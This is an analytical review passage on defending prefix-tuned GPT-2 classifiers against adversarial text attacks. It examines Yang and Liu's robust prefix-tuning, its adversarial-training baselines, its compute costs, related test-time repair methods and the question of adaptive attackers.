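Adversarial training works the same way on a prefix as on a full set of weights, except that the defender can adjust only 491,520 parameters instead of 345 million. Yang and Liu trained prefixes this way, using perturbed embeddings and real attacks, as baselines for their own defence.

### Perturbed embeddings

The attacker takes ten steps within a ball of radius 5 and can perturb the text being classified but not the fixed question after it. Training ran for 100 epochs on SST-2 (6,920 training sentences) and for 25 epochs on the much larger AG's News (115,000 items) and SNLI (550,152 pairs).

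Yang and Liu tested two versions of the ball. With $r_i$ for the perturbation of token $i$, the limits are

$$\text{word level: } \|r_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i \qquad\quad \text{sentence level: } \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \|r_i\|_2^2} \le \epsilon$$

The word-level attacker is much stronger than the sentence-level one. In a 20-token sentence, it can move every token by 5, while a sentence-level attacker that spreads its budget evenly can move each by only $5/\sqrt{20}$, or about 1.1. The results are accuracies in per cent.

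| Data | Training | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | Universal trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Ordinary | 92.48 | 16.64 | 1.92 | 31.58 | 8.84 | 5.05 |
| SST-2 | Word level | 93.74 | 30.53 | 8.18 | 33.11 | 27.51 | 8.95 |
| SST-2 | Sentence level | 93.57 | 30.64 | 7.25 | 35.42 | 25.04 | 4.88 |
| AG's News | Ordinary | 86.42 | 43.00 | 24.55 | 43.20 | 43.22 | 52.20 |
| AG's News | Word level | 89.46 | 50.91 | 26.30 | 45.25 | 47.11 | 59.74 |
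| AG's News | Sentence level | 90.18 | 49.97 | 24.87 | 44.54 | 46.41 | 38.11 |
| SNLI | Ordinary | 72.48 | 25.51 | 29.69 | 42.46 | 32.88 | 30.20 |
| SNLI | Word level | 77.22 | 27.43 | 28.58 | 46.83 | 34.94 | 35.76 |
| SNLI | Sentence level | 78.99 | 25.75 | 28.26 | 44.54 | 31.94 | 41.77 |

On SST-2, adversarial training of the prefix alone raised accuracy under PWWS from 16.64% to about 30.5%, still far below the 48.38% from adversarial fine-tuning of the whole model. The prefix also started lower, since ordinary fine-tuning scores 24.77%. Balakrishnan et al. (2022) also found prefix-tuning less robust than fine-tuning on text that is noisy rather than adversarially attacked. Its performance dropped significantly on most of their corrupted datasets as the noise increased.

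Part of the improvement under attack reflects higher clean accuracy. Attack success rate is a fairer measure because it leaves out the texts the model already got wrong. Under PWWS, it fell from 82% to 67% on SST-2, and from 50% to 43% (word-level training) or 45% (sentence-level training) on AG's News. On SNLI, clean accuracy improved, but attack success rate barely changed with word-level training, from 64.8% to 64.5%, and rose to 67.4% with sentence-level training.

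Universal triggers still succeed against an adversarially trained prefix, as they do against full fine-tuning. On SST-2, accuracy stayed below 10%, and on AG's News it rose to 59.74% with one version of the perturbation ball and fell to 38.11% with the other.

The SST-2 rows may have the wrong labels. The table above follows Yang and Liu's appendix results for all three datasets, but their early stopping results assign the same two sets of SST-2 figures to the opposite versions. Their main results table mixes the two sets, pairing the undefended prefix that scored 93.57% on clean text with the other prefix's defended result. The labels hardly matter for the undefended prefixes, whose results under PWWS differ by only two sentences out of 1,821. They matter more for the benefit of adding a test-time prefix, which is 27.0 points under PWWS for one version and 22.6 for the other.

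### Why clean accuracy went up

Unlike adversarial fine-tuning of the whole model, adversarial training of a prefix raised clean accuracy by about 1 point on SST-2, 3 to 4 points on AG's News, and 5 to 6.5 points on SNLI.

One likely reason is that a prefix learns slowly. Yang and Liu found that adversarial training lowered the training loss faster per epoch and generalised better. On the two larger datasets, 25 epochs may not have been enough for the ordinary prefix to finish learning. Training it for as much GPU time as the adversarial prefix would test this and might close some of the gap.

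Chen, Huang and Cheng (2023) offer another explanation in *PTP*. They plotted the loss of a model with trained prompt vectors as the input embeddings changed, and found sharp peaks close to the original input. Training on both clean and slightly perturbed inputs smoothed out these peaks. This training raised the average score of a frozen BERT large with prompt vectors at every layer by 1.94 points on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks.

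The perturbations do not have to be adversarial to improve clean accuracy, and random noise can probably provide most of the gain. In Chen and colleagues' results for BERT large, adding random noise to a few embeddings raised the average by about 1.65 points, which was most of the gain from adversarial perturbations, without an inner loop. Using an attack algorithm to replace real words raised it by only about 0.45. They did not attack the finished models, so the smoother loss is evidence about clean accuracy and training stability but little evidence about robustness.

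### Training on real attacks

Yang and Liu also ran an attack on each SST-2 batch during training and added the altered texts to the training data. They did this separately with PWWS, VIPER and SCPN, and tested each prefix after 20, 50 and 100 epochs.

| Attack used in training | Epochs | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | Universal trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 92.48 | 16.64 | 1.92 | 31.58 | 8.84 | 5.05 |
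| PWWS | 20 | 87.15 | 48.11 | 42.12 | 48.11 | 47.01 | 10.43 |
| PWWS | 50 | 86.82 | 55.08 | 35.04 | 44.65 | 49.37 | 3.13 |
| PWWS | 100 | 91.21 | 56.62 | 23.01 | 38.55 | 45.14 | 7.91 |
| VIPER | 20 | 82.59 | 38.93 | 53.32 | 50.85 | 37.51 | 10.49 |
| VIPER | 50 | 90.06 | 36.02 | 63.64 | 45.47 | 30.97 | 21.03 |
| VIPER | 100 | 93.63 | 25.54 | 52.22 | 36.19 | 21.75 | 5.22 |
| SCPN | 20 | 72.27 | 41.35 | 40.14 | 54.64 | 42.17 | 16.20 |
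| SCPN | 50 | 87.64 | 34.32 | 43.33 | 62.93 | 35.04 | 10.38 |
| SCPN | 100 | 89.13 | 28.45 | 39.32 | 59.91 | 23.39 | 2.69 |

Training on PWWS steadily raised accuracy under PWWS but reduced robustness to most other attacks. Between 20 and 100 epochs, accuracy fell from 42.12% to 23.01% under VIPER and from 48.11% to 38.55% under SCPN. Accuracy under TextBugger, which also swaps words for synonyms, changed less. Even after 100 epochs, all three prefixes were more robust than the ordinary prefix to every attack that alters the sentence itself, but none withstood triggers.

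Yang and Liu suggest that the prefix overfits to the type of attack in its training data. That fits the PWWS results but cannot fully explain those for VIPER and SCPN. For these two, accuracy under the attack used in training also peaked at 50 epochs and then fell, by 11.4 and 3.0 points respectively, while clean accuracy rose. The prefix seems to fit the clean examples more closely as training continues, and to lose some robustness of every kind in the process.

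The PWWS prefix trained for 20 epochs performs about as well as adversarial fine-tuning of the whole model under PWWS (48.11% and 48.38%) and SCPN (48.11% and 48.27%), and better under VIPER and TextBugger. However, the prefix had the advantage of training on PWWS, one of the test attacks, and its clean accuracy was 6.5 points lower. Still, a prefix evidently has enough parameters to reach this level of robustness, so the poor results with perturbed embeddings must come at least partly from the training method.

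### The KL loss that failed

Yang and Liu also tried penalising the KL divergence between predictions on clean and perturbed text, as SMART does. They trained on SST-2 for 20 epochs, once with a penalty weight $\beta$ of 1 and once with a weight of 4. Both runs began with a very large training loss. With $\beta = 4$, accuracy on the development set was zero after every epoch. With $\beta = 1$, it stayed at zero for 15 epochs, reached about 27% at the 17th and was back at zero by the 19th.

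A score of zero is surprising on a two-class task, since always answering "positive" gets about half the sentences right. It is possible because the model answers by predicting the next token from its whole vocabulary, and the prefix had most likely not even taught it to use one of the two label words.

The optimiser therefore failed to minimise the loss, rather than trading accuracy for robustness. A prefix that made the model give "positive" and "negative" a probability of one half each, whatever the text, would be useless for classification. But its predictions would never change, so the KL penalty would be zero and the total loss would be $\log 2$, or 0.69, which is far lower than the loss training reached.

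Yang and Liu attribute the failure to the difficulty of optimising so few parameters. The many epochs that prefixes need are one sign that they are hard to train, and unstable results are another. When Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa large with five random seeds on RTE, a small dataset of sentence pairs, the scores had a variance of 1.45 with prompt vectors and 0.12 with full fine-tuning. When training is this unstable, a penalty that starts out very large could easily outweigh the signal from the labels.

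The number of parameters is probably not the only cause. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) has since trained LoRA matrices, adapters and bias terms on one-step perturbations, and improved accuracy on both clean and noisy text. It did not test prefixes or use a KL penalty in its own method, but it began with three epochs of ordinary training. Starting from a trained prefix and raising $\beta$ gradually might have kept the KL runs from failing too, just as enlarging the boxes gradually helps certified training.

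The failure also limits what we can conclude from the baselines. Yang and Liu left out most newer forms of adversarial training, partly because of the training time and partly because they considered the methods KL-based. The omitted methods include FreeLB, although its basic update has no KL term and would have needed slightly fewer passes than the method they used. A better adversarially trained prefix may well be possible.

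### Training time

Yang and Liu measured training time on NVIDIA 3090 GPUs. The totals below multiply their minutes per epoch by the number of epochs.

| Data | Training | GPU minutes per epoch | Epochs | Total GPU minutes | Relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Ordinary | 3.7 | 100 | 370 | 1 |
| SST-2 | Perturbed embeddings | 17.7 | 100 | 1,770 | 4.8 |
| SST-2 | VIPER attacks | 47.3 | 100 | 4,730 | 12.8 |
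| SST-2 | PWWS attacks | 82.5 | 100 | 8,250 | 22.3 |
| SST-2 | SCPN attacks | 285.3 | 100 | 28,530 | 77.1 |
| AG's News | Ordinary | 19.7 | 25 | 493 | 1 |
| AG's News | Perturbed embeddings | 223.0 | 25 | 5,575 | 11.3 |
| SNLI | Ordinary | 55.4 | 25 | 1,385 | 1 |
| SNLI | Perturbed embeddings | 641.1 | 25 | 16,028 | 11.6 |

Training time per epoch on SST-2 rises by a factor of 4.8, less than the 11 expected from the number of passes. The difference may come from work that every epoch needs regardless of the training method, such as validation. If this work takes $F$ minutes and one round of passes takes $c$ minutes, then $F + c = 3.7$ and $F + 11c = 17.7$, which gives $c = 1.4$ and $F = 2.3$. This fixed time would be negligible on a dataset the size of SNLI.

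Adversarial training on SNLI took 11 days of GPU time, and PWWS attacks succeed against the resulting prefix as often as against the ordinary one. SCPN training on the small SST-2 dataset would take almost 20 days on one GPU, which explains why Yang and Liu did not train on real attacks for the other datasets.

A prefix saves storage, but here it needs much more computation than full fine-tuning. On SST-2, training the prefix for 100 adversarial epochs takes as many passes as 1,100 ordinary epochs, while adversarial fine-tuning takes as many as 33 ordinary epochs. Freezing the model's weights makes each pass only somewhat faster.

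Stopping early saves training time. Adversarial training completes about 20 epochs in the time ordinary training takes to complete 100, and by then the training losses are about equal. At that point, the two adversarial prefixes scored 90.88% and 89.51% on clean text, below the ordinary prefix's 92.48%. Yang and Liu conclude that the method is not competitive in practice.

That judgment seems too harsh for the early-stopped version, which took the same GPU time as the ordinary prefix. Its accuracy was 1.6 to 3.0 points lower on clean text but 15 to 18 points higher under PWWS, 15 to 20 under VIPER and 18 to 20 under TextBugger. It was also more robust to PWWS and VIPER than a prefix trained the same way for 100 epochs. Some of the gain over the ordinary prefix may come from stopping early rather than from adversarial training, since the comparison doesn't include an ordinary prefix stopped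 at epoch 20.

When more GPU time is available, training on real attacks makes better use of it than training on perturbed embeddings. Twenty epochs with PWWS take 1,650 GPU minutes, slightly less than 100 epochs with perturbed embeddings. Training with PWWS gave 48% accuracy under PWWS and 42% under VIPER, compared with 31% and about 8% for perturbed embeddings, but its clean accuracy was 87% rather than 94%. Whether the added robustness is worth the lower clean accuracy depends on how often the classifier will face attacks.

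## A second prefix tuned on each test batch

Yang and Liu's defence, robust prefix-tuning, moves the extra work from training to inference. It keeps a trained prefix fixed and adds a second one, which it tunes anew for each test batch. This tuning doesn't require the correct labels or any knowledge of the attack.

### The algorithm

The model gives its answer at the answer marker after the question. An attack changes the activations at this position layer by layer until the model predicts the wrong label. The method records the pattern of these activations when the model answers correctly and steers the activations of new texts towards it.

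The method first runs the training set through the model with its trained prefix and keeps only the texts the model classifies correctly. For each layer $j$, the activations for these texts at the answer position form a matrix $H_C^{(j)}$ with one row per text and 1,024 columns.

The second step uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which these rows vary most. If the columns of $V^{(j)}$ are the leading directions, each of length one, then

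$$Q^{(j)} = V^{(j)} V^{(j)\top}$$

projects any activation $h$ onto the subspace that these directions span. The remainder, $h(I - Q^{(j)})$, is the part of the activation outside the subspace, and its length is the distance from $h$ to the subspace. These two steps happen once, before any test text arrives.

The third step happens during inference. The system adds a second prefix $P'_\psi$ to the trained one, so the activations at prefix position $i$ become $P_\theta[i,:] + P'_\psi[i,:]$. It then adjusts $\psi$ to bring the batch's activations closer to the subspaces:

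$$\min_{\psi} \; \|D_0\|_2 + \|D_1\|_2 + \dots + \|D_{N-1}\|_2, \qquad D_j = H_T^{(j)} - H_T^{(j)} Q^{(j)}$$

Here $H_T^{(j)}$ contains the test batch's activations at the answer position in layer $j$, and $D_j$ is the part of them outside that layer's subspace. After 5 or 10 gradient steps, the model classifies the batch with the combined prefix, and the system discards the second prefix. Yang and Liu set $N = 3$, so they tune only the bottom three layers of the second prefix, which have 61,440 parameters, an eighth as many as in the trained prefix.

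A toy model with two-number activations shows what the tuning can and cannot repair. Four correctly classified training reviews have activations $(3.7, 3.4)$ and $(4.3, 2.6)$, both positive, and $(-4.3, -2.6)$ and $(-3.7, -3.4)$, both negative. They average to zero and lie close to a line in the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, which accounts for 99% of their variance. Taking this line as the subspace gives

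$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rest of the model outputs "positive" if the activation's first number is larger than its second. A new positive review has the activation $(4, 3)$, but an attack moves it to $(2, 4)$, which flips the output. The part of $(2, 4)$ outside the subspace is $(-1.2, 1.6)$, so its distance from the subspace is 2.

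Suppose each step on the second prefix moves the activation 0.4 towards the line. After three steps the activation is at $(2.72, 3.04)$, and the answer is still wrong. The fourth step takes it to $(2.96, 2.72)$, which gives "positive", and the fifth takes it to $(3.2, 2.4)$, which is on the line.

The repaired activation is still at distance 1 from the original $(4, 3)$. Tuning removed the part of the error perpendicular to the line and left the part along it. If an attack had moved the activation along the line to $(-4, -3)$, the answer would be wrong, but the activation's distance from the line would be zero, so tuning would change nothing.

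In GPT-2, the second prefix can influence the activation only through the attention layers, so it may not be able to move the activation straight towards the subspace.

### Results

The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after adding the second prefix. The adversarial rows use prefixes trained on word-level perturbations.

| Data | Trained prefix | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | Universal trigger |
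|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Ordinary | 92.48 → 92.59 | 16.64 → 50.36 | 1.92 → 44.65 | 31.58 → 58.54 | 8.84 → 46.68 | 5.05 → 85.72 |
| SST-2 | Adversarial | 93.74 → 93.79 | 30.53 → 57.55 | 8.18 → 43.60 | 33.11 → 60.68 | 27.51 → 57.17 | 8.95 → 91.05 |
| AG's News | Ordinary | 86.42 → 86.50 | 43.00 → 53.91 | 24.55 → 24.93 | 43.20 → 48.38 | 43.22 → 51.79 | 52.20 → 76.47 |
| AG's News | Adversarial | 89.46 → 90.26 | 50.91 → 56.45 | 26.30 → 31.25 | 45.25 → 48.03 | 47.11 → 54.66 | 59.74 → 87.26 |
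| SNLI | Ordinary | 72.48 → 72.74 | 25.51 → 34.68 | 29.69 → 33.64 | 42.46 → 43.37 | 32.88 → 36.59 | 30.20 → 71.03 |
| SNLI | Adversarial | 77.22 → 77.65 | 27.43 → 33.88 | 28.58 → 33.98 | 46.83 → 46.92 | 34.94 → 38.21 | 35.76 → 76.15 |

On SST-2, the ordinary prefix with a second prefix beats adversarial fine-tuning of the whole model against all five attacks, although its clean accuracy is about one point lower. The margin is two points under PWWS and TextBugger but over 70 points under universal triggers, where adversarial fine-tuning scored 14.17%. These results assume that the attacks fairly tested the complete system, which is open to doubt.

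The gains are much smaller on AG's News and SNLI than on SST-2. Against triggers, where the gains are largest, adding the second prefix to the ordinary one brought gains of 24 points on AG's News, 41 on SNLI and 81 on SST-2. Under PWWS, the second prefix lowered the attack success rate from 82% to 46% on SST-2, from 50% to 38% on AG's News and from 65% to 52% on SNLI. Accuracy on SNLI under PWWS, VIPER and TextBugger stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing. Against VIPER on AG's News, adding the second prefix to the ordinary one made almost no difference.

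Clean accuracy hardly changed. On SST-2, adding the second prefix to the ordinary one produced two more correct answers out of 1,821. Activations of clean texts should already lie close to the subspaces, so the tuning has little to correct.

The second prefix also helps prefixes trained on real attacks. Here Yang and Liu computed the subspaces from correctly classified texts, both clean and attacked. On SST-2, the prefix trained on PWWS for 100 epochs improved from 56.62% to 62.55% under PWWS and from 23.01% to 46.95% under VIPER, while clean accuracy fell from 91.21% to 90.39%. The method therefore recovers much of the general robustness lost during prolonged training on one attack. It did not help where training on the same attack had already worked best. The prefix trained on VIPER for 50 epochs went from 63.64% to 63.21% under VIPER.

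### Why only the bottom three layers

Yang and Liu chose which layers to tune by experiment on the SST-2 development set. They tuned either the bottom $N$ layers or the top $N$, varying $N$ from 0 to 24 in steps of three. Tuning the bottom layers improved robustness more. They attribute this to errors building up from layer to layer, which an early correction partly prevents.

For attacks that alter the sentence itself, tuning any number of layers up to the bottom 15 gave similar results, slightly better than tuning more. For universal triggers, tuning the bottom three was clearly best. Yang and Liu suggest that activations in low layers carry more information about word positions, which matters because a trigger in front of the text shifts every word to the right. They did not test the effect of this shift on its own. Inserting harmless text as long as the trigger would show whether the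 shift causes any of the damage.

### Single texts and mixed batches

The main experiments used batches as large as GPU memory allowed, and every text in a batch had undergone the same attack. A deployed classifier may have to classify each text as it arrives, in a batch of 1. With that batch size on SST-2, accuracy under trigger attacks fell from 85.72% to 73.09%, while the other results barely changed.

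Much of this drop occurs because, for batches with more than one text, the loss subtracts the batch's mean activation from every row before projecting. Yang and Liu skip this step for a single text because it would leave only zeros. They also tried subtracting a fixed mean, computed beforehand from the correctly classified training texts.

| Batch size | Mean subtracted | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | TextBugger | Universal trigger |
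|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as fits | Batch | 92.59 | 50.36 | 44.65 | 46.68 | 85.72 |
| 4 | Batch | 92.64 | 50.36 | 45.85 | 49.31 | 86.66 |
| 4 | None | 92.59 | 51.84 | 43.44 | 47.89 | 80.23 |
| 2 | Batch | 92.48 | 49.92 | 45.74 | 48.93 | 84.73 |
| 2 | None | 92.53 | 51.13 | 42.89 | 48.00 | 78.20 |
| 1 | None | 92.64 | 51.46 | 43.99 | 46.73 | 73.09 |
| 1 | Training | 92.53 | 49.48 | 40.25 | 48.98 | 87.92 |

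With the training mean, tuning on a single text defends better against triggers than tuning on a full batch, though it does about four points worse under VIPER. It looks like the sensible choice for a live system, but Yang and Liu tested it only on SST-2 with the ordinary prefix.

With two texts in a batch, subtracting the batch mean from their activations leaves half the difference between them, with opposite signs. Any shift that a trigger causes equally in both texts cancels out, so the loss does not depend on it. Accuracy under triggers was still 84.73%. The defence must therefore also correct how the trigger changes the differences between texts, beyond measuring and reversing a common shift as the toy example might suggest.

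On AG's News, processing one text at a time also changes accuracy under other attacks. With the ordinary prefix, accuracy under PWWS fell from 53.91% to 46.47%, which cut the gain from the second prefix from 10.9 points to 3.5. Accuracy under VIPER rose from 24.93% to 35.82%. With the adversarially trained prefix, accuracy changed by at most about three points under any attack.

In live use, the defender also doesn't know which attack, if any, has altered a text. Yang and Liu simulated this by combining two versions of the test set, such as the clean texts and the same texts under TextBugger. They used an adversarially trained prefix and a batch size of 1. They chose the learning rate and number of steps once, on development data attacked with triggers, and kept them for every text. On the SST-2 version of this mixture, accuracy rose from 60.65% to 69.71%. Separate settings for the clean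 and attacked halves would have raised it to 74.66%, so about a third of that larger gain depended on knowing whether a text had been attacked.

The corresponding figures for AG's News overstate the benefit, because the baseline looks too low. With a fixed prefix, the model classifies each text independently, so its accuracy on an equal mix of two sets of texts must be the mean of its accuracies on each set. For clean and TextBugger texts that mean is $(89.46 + 47.11)/2 = 68.3\%$, but Yang and Liu list 52.38%. The table below uses the means for AG's News and the published figures for SST-2, which are within about a point of the corresponding means.

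| Mixture | SST-2, trained prefix | SST-2, second prefix added | AG's News, trained prefix | AG's News, second prefix added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and TextBugger | 60.65 | 69.71 | 68.3 | 71.36 |
| Clean and PWWS | 62.27 | 71.11 | 70.2 | 71.39 |
| VIPER and TextBugger | 17.76 | 46.02 | 36.7 | 42.84 |
| SCPN and TextBugger | 29.57 | 55.63 | 46.2 | 49.04 |
| Triggers and TextBugger | 18.12 | 70.04 | 53.4 | 69.88 |

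On the first mixture, the gain on AG's News is then 3 points instead of the 19 that the published baseline implies. The second prefix still helps there when many of the texts contain triggers.

### What the second prefix does to attention

Yang and Liu looked for an explanation in the model's attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. One example of an attack within the sentence is "One from te hart", the misspelt review that the trained prefix classifies as negative. The misspelling disturbs the attention pattern in the final layer. After the second prefix is tuned, that layer spreads its attention almost evenly over its inputs, and the prediction returns to "positive". Other attacks within the sentence produced similar attention patterns.

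By the final layer, the vector at each position already combines information from many words, so evenly distributed attention over these vectors does not show that the model now gives every word equal weight. Yang and Liu make this point and cite work showing that attention is an unreliable guide to importance.

For triggers, they used a different measure, attention multiplied by the gradient, and found a different pattern. In "lifts mates who it's just filler", the three trigger words had most of the importance. Tuning the bottom three layers moved importance to "filler", the word that makes the review negative. Tuning all 24 layers did not, and the prediction stayed wrong.

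They then checked the trigger result across the whole development set, using one score for how much the trigger distracts the model and another for how well the model picks out the essential word. Tuning three layers beat the other methods on both scores ($p < 0.001$), so the explanation for triggers is better supported than the one for misspellings. The evidence is still correlational, because a model that classifies correctly would probably rate the right word as important however it had been repaired. Forcing the final layer to spread its attention evenly, without a second prefix, would directly test the first explanation.

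### Is the cost negligible?

Yang and Liu present the method as a way to avoid the computation that adversarial training requires, and they call the time spent tuning during inference negligible compared with adversarial prefix-tuning. Their measurements below are in GPU minutes for each complete test set.

| Data | Test texts | Ordinary inference | With second prefix | Ratio | Preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
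| SST-2 | 1,821 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| AG's News | 7,600 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 69.9 |
| SNLI | 10,000 | 0.7 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 721.5 |

A few extra minutes are indeed negligible next to the 16,028 GPU minutes of adversarial prefix-tuning on SNLI. But training happens once, while the inference cost recurs with every text. The fair comparison is between the training time saved and the extra inference time accumulated over the system's lifetime. The two are equal after

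$$n^* = \frac{T_{\text{adv}} - T_{\text{ord}} - T_{\text{pre}}}{t_{\text{second}} - t_{\text{ord}}}$$

texts. The numerator contains the total times for adversarial training, ordinary training and preprocessing, and the denominator contains the inference times per text with and without the second prefix.

| | SST-2 | AG's News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time saved (GPU minutes) | (17.7 − 3.7) × 100 = 1,400 | (223.0 − 19.7) × 25 = 5,082.5 | (641.1 − 55.4) × 25 = 14,642.5 |
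| After preprocessing | 1,399 | 5,012.6 | 13,921 |
| Extra inference time per text (GPU minutes) | 0.7 / 1,821 = 0.000384 | 5.3 / 7,600 = 0.000697 | 5.8 / 10,000 = 0.000580 |
| Break-even point | 3.6 million texts | 7.2 million texts | 24.0 million texts |

The SST-2 figure is the least exact because the published times are rounded, so it could be between 3.2 and 4.2 million texts. A classifier that handles one text per second would reach the three break-even points after about 42, 83 and 278 days. At 100 texts per second, it would reach them all within three days, the first after about ten hours. The claim therefore holds for a research benchmark or a little-used service, but not for a busy comment filter. Processing texts one at a time would probably lower the break-even points, since a GPU works more efficiently on large batches.

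The choice of baseline matters even more. On SST-2, adversarial prefix-tuning stopped after 20 epochs takes no longer than training the ordinary prefix, so the second prefix saves no training time over it. The second prefix probably saves no time over adversarial fine-tuning of the whole model either, since that needs only about a third as many passes as the ordinary prefix's 100 epochs. The better argument for the second prefix is that it was more robust than either baseline under every attack Yang and Liu ran, and that it leaves the model unchanged.

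A more careful implementation might reduce inference time. The loss depends only on the bottom three of 24 layers, so each tuning step could run only those layers. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, ten such steps take as long as $10 \times 3 \times 3/24 = 3.75$ full forward passes. The final prediction adds one more, for a total of 4.75, which is well below the measured ratio on SNLI.

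Preprocessing SNLI takes 12 hours of GPU time, more than half as long as training the ordinary prefix. Running the model apparently accounts for only a small part of this, since a forward pass over all 550,152 training pairs would take about 39 minutes at the measured test speed. Yang and Liu point out that a random sample of the correctly classified texts would be enough, because these texts far outnumber the 1,024 dimensions of an activation.

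Storage is less of a concern. The trained prefix takes up 1.9MB. Each projection matrix has 1,024 by 1,024 entries of four bytes, or about 4MB, so the matrices for three layers take up 12MB. The second prefix is temporary and doesn't need to be stored. The total is about 14MB per task, which is seven times the size of an ordinary prefix but only 2% of the 725MB for a fully fine-tuned copy of GPT-2.

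### Faster corrections and other repairs

Later work has taken up the idea of repairing a model's internal state during inference, but has not repeated Yang and Liu's experiments. The most closely related paper is *PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Like Yang and Liu, Chen and colleagues treat the repair as an optimal control problem, in which the model's layers are successive moments in time and a controller corrects the state along the way. They also find subspaces from correctly classified training texts. But they change the activations directly at every layer, without a prefix, and use a formula instead of gradient steps.

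The formula rests on the assumption that each layer merely rotates its input. The best correction then leaves the part of an activation inside the subspace alone and multiplies the part outside by

$$\alpha_t = \frac{c}{1 + \lambda_{t+1} + c}$$

where $c$ is a penalty on large corrections and $\lambda_{t+1}$, which one can compute beforehand, accounts for the layers still to come. If an attack adds an error with a part $z^{\parallel}$ inside the subspace and a part $z^{\perp}$ outside, the squared error that remains at layer $t$ is

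$$\prod_{s=0}^{t-1} \alpha_s^2 \, \|z^{\perp}\|_2^2 + \|z^{\parallel}\|_2^2$$

In the toy example above, the inside part has length 1 and the outside part has length 2. No choice of $c$ reduces the inside part. Setting $c = 0$ removes the outside part and leaves an error of length 1, the same as after the five gradient steps.

Real layers do more than rotate their inputs, but Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the formula worked at least as well as an iterative solver when the subspaces were accurate. They tested RoBERTa large on SNLI, with subspaces that capture 99% of the variance.

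| Method | Clean | TextBugger | TextFooler | Seconds per 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 92.39 | 33.72 | 26.43 | 36.0 |
| Formula | 91.98 | 42.39 | 36.92 | 36.5 |
| Iterative solver | 92.11 | 39.18 | 32.27 | 263.8 |

The formula added about 1% to inference time, while the iterative solver, which runs forward and backward passes as Yang and Liu's tuning does, made inference seven times slower. But when the subspaces captured only 85% of the variance, clean accuracy dropped to 44.54% with the formula and 86.52% with the solver.

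OPT-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-weight model of the same general type as GPT-2, gained more. On SNLI, the correction raised its accuracy from 17.57% to 41.79% under TextBugger and from 16.64% to 44.70% under TextFooler, but lowered clean accuracy from 91.24% to 88.69%. These gains are much larger than Yang and Liu's on the same dataset, although the models and attack settings differ. They suggest that the subspaces account for most of the benefit and that a prefix is just one, slow way of applying the correction. On ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool language models, accuracy rose by only about one point on average.

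Doing less work per input can also speed up test-time tuning. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) applies test-time prompt tuning to models that match images with text, and tunes on many altered views of each image. Using 16 views instead of 64 cut the time per image to less than a fifth and kept accuracy stable. The attacks there change pixels, so the result is little evidence about robustness to altered words, but it shows that the first settings researchers try may be needlessly slow.

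*Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation* (McDermott, Yang and Mao, 2023) repairs the text instead of the activations. The defence masks each word in turn and has BERT predict it from the rest of the sentence. It ranks the words by how poorly BERT predicts them, then replaces up to three with more likely words of similar meaning. It checks the meaning with a second set of word vectors, because BERT alone might well replace "good" with "bad".

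They attacked a BERT classifier until they had 1,000 successful attacks of each kind, then applied the defence to the altered texts. On AG's News, it reversed 68.8% of the successful PWWS attacks and 79.0% of the TextFooler attacks, and 98.2% of the correctly classified clean texts stayed correct. Without the defence, the classifier labelled 41.2% of all texts correctly under PWWS. If the defence kept all of those correct, accuracy under PWWS would rise to about 78%.

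McDermott and colleagues argue that their method is much faster than gradient-based tuning because it needs only forward passes. But it needs one for every word, and in their tests the average AG's News item had 53 words and the average Yelp review had 179. A GPU can process the masked copies in parallel, whereas gradient steps must run one after another, so the user may wait less even when the total computation is greater. The paper gives no timings that would show whether this is the case.

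The repairs failed most often when the attack had pushed the classifier far towards the wrong answer. On AG's News, the classifier's average loss on PWWS texts was 1.58 where the repair succeeded and 2.75 where it failed. PWWS and TextFooler stop as soon as the label flips, so many of their texts lie just across the decision boundary, where a small correction is enough. If an attacker kept changing words after that point, the texts would be harder to repair.

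## Whether test-time tuning survives an attacker who knows about it

An attacker who knows about the tuning can keep changing a text after the undefended model's label flips, until the second prefix can no longer correct the label.

In the toy model from the previous section, moving the activation from $(4, 3)$ by as little as 0.71 flips the undefended answer. The attack there moved it to $(2, 4)$, and five tuning steps of 0.4 repaired the answer. If the attack had moved it to $(2, 5)$, the same five steps would have brought it only to $(3.2, 3.4)$, where the answer is still wrong. The shortest move that leaves the answer wrong after five steps is 2.69, so tuning does make the attacker's job harder here. But a test using attacks that stop as soon as the undefended label flips would show the defence repairing every text, which greatly overstates its value.

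### How Yang and Liu built their attacks

The published results appear to use transferred attacks, built against the model with only its original prefix. In their conference slides, Yang and Liu show a misspelt review that fools the ordinary prefix, then give the same review to the defended system. They do the same with the trigger "lifts mates who". Their tests on mixed data also make most sense if the altered texts already existed as a fixed set. None of this is direct evidence of which system the attacks queried, so the question remains open.

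If the attacks on the second prefix were transferred from the ordinary prefix, the baselines probably faced a harder test. On SST-2, triggers still worked well against the adversarially trained prefixes and the adversarially fine-tuned model, which suggests that Yang and Liu searched for new triggers against each of them. The second prefix's large gain under triggers would then be partly due to the triggers transferring poorly.

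Almost any change to the prefix might weaken a transferred attack. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, found that the success of attacks on models that match images with text depends on the text prompt. Those attacks change pixels, but one could check for a similar effect in GPT-2 by training two ordinary prefixes from different random seeds. If attacks that succeed against the first prefix often fail against the second, part of the gain from test-time tuning does not come from repairing activations.

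### Closed-loop control under an adaptive attack

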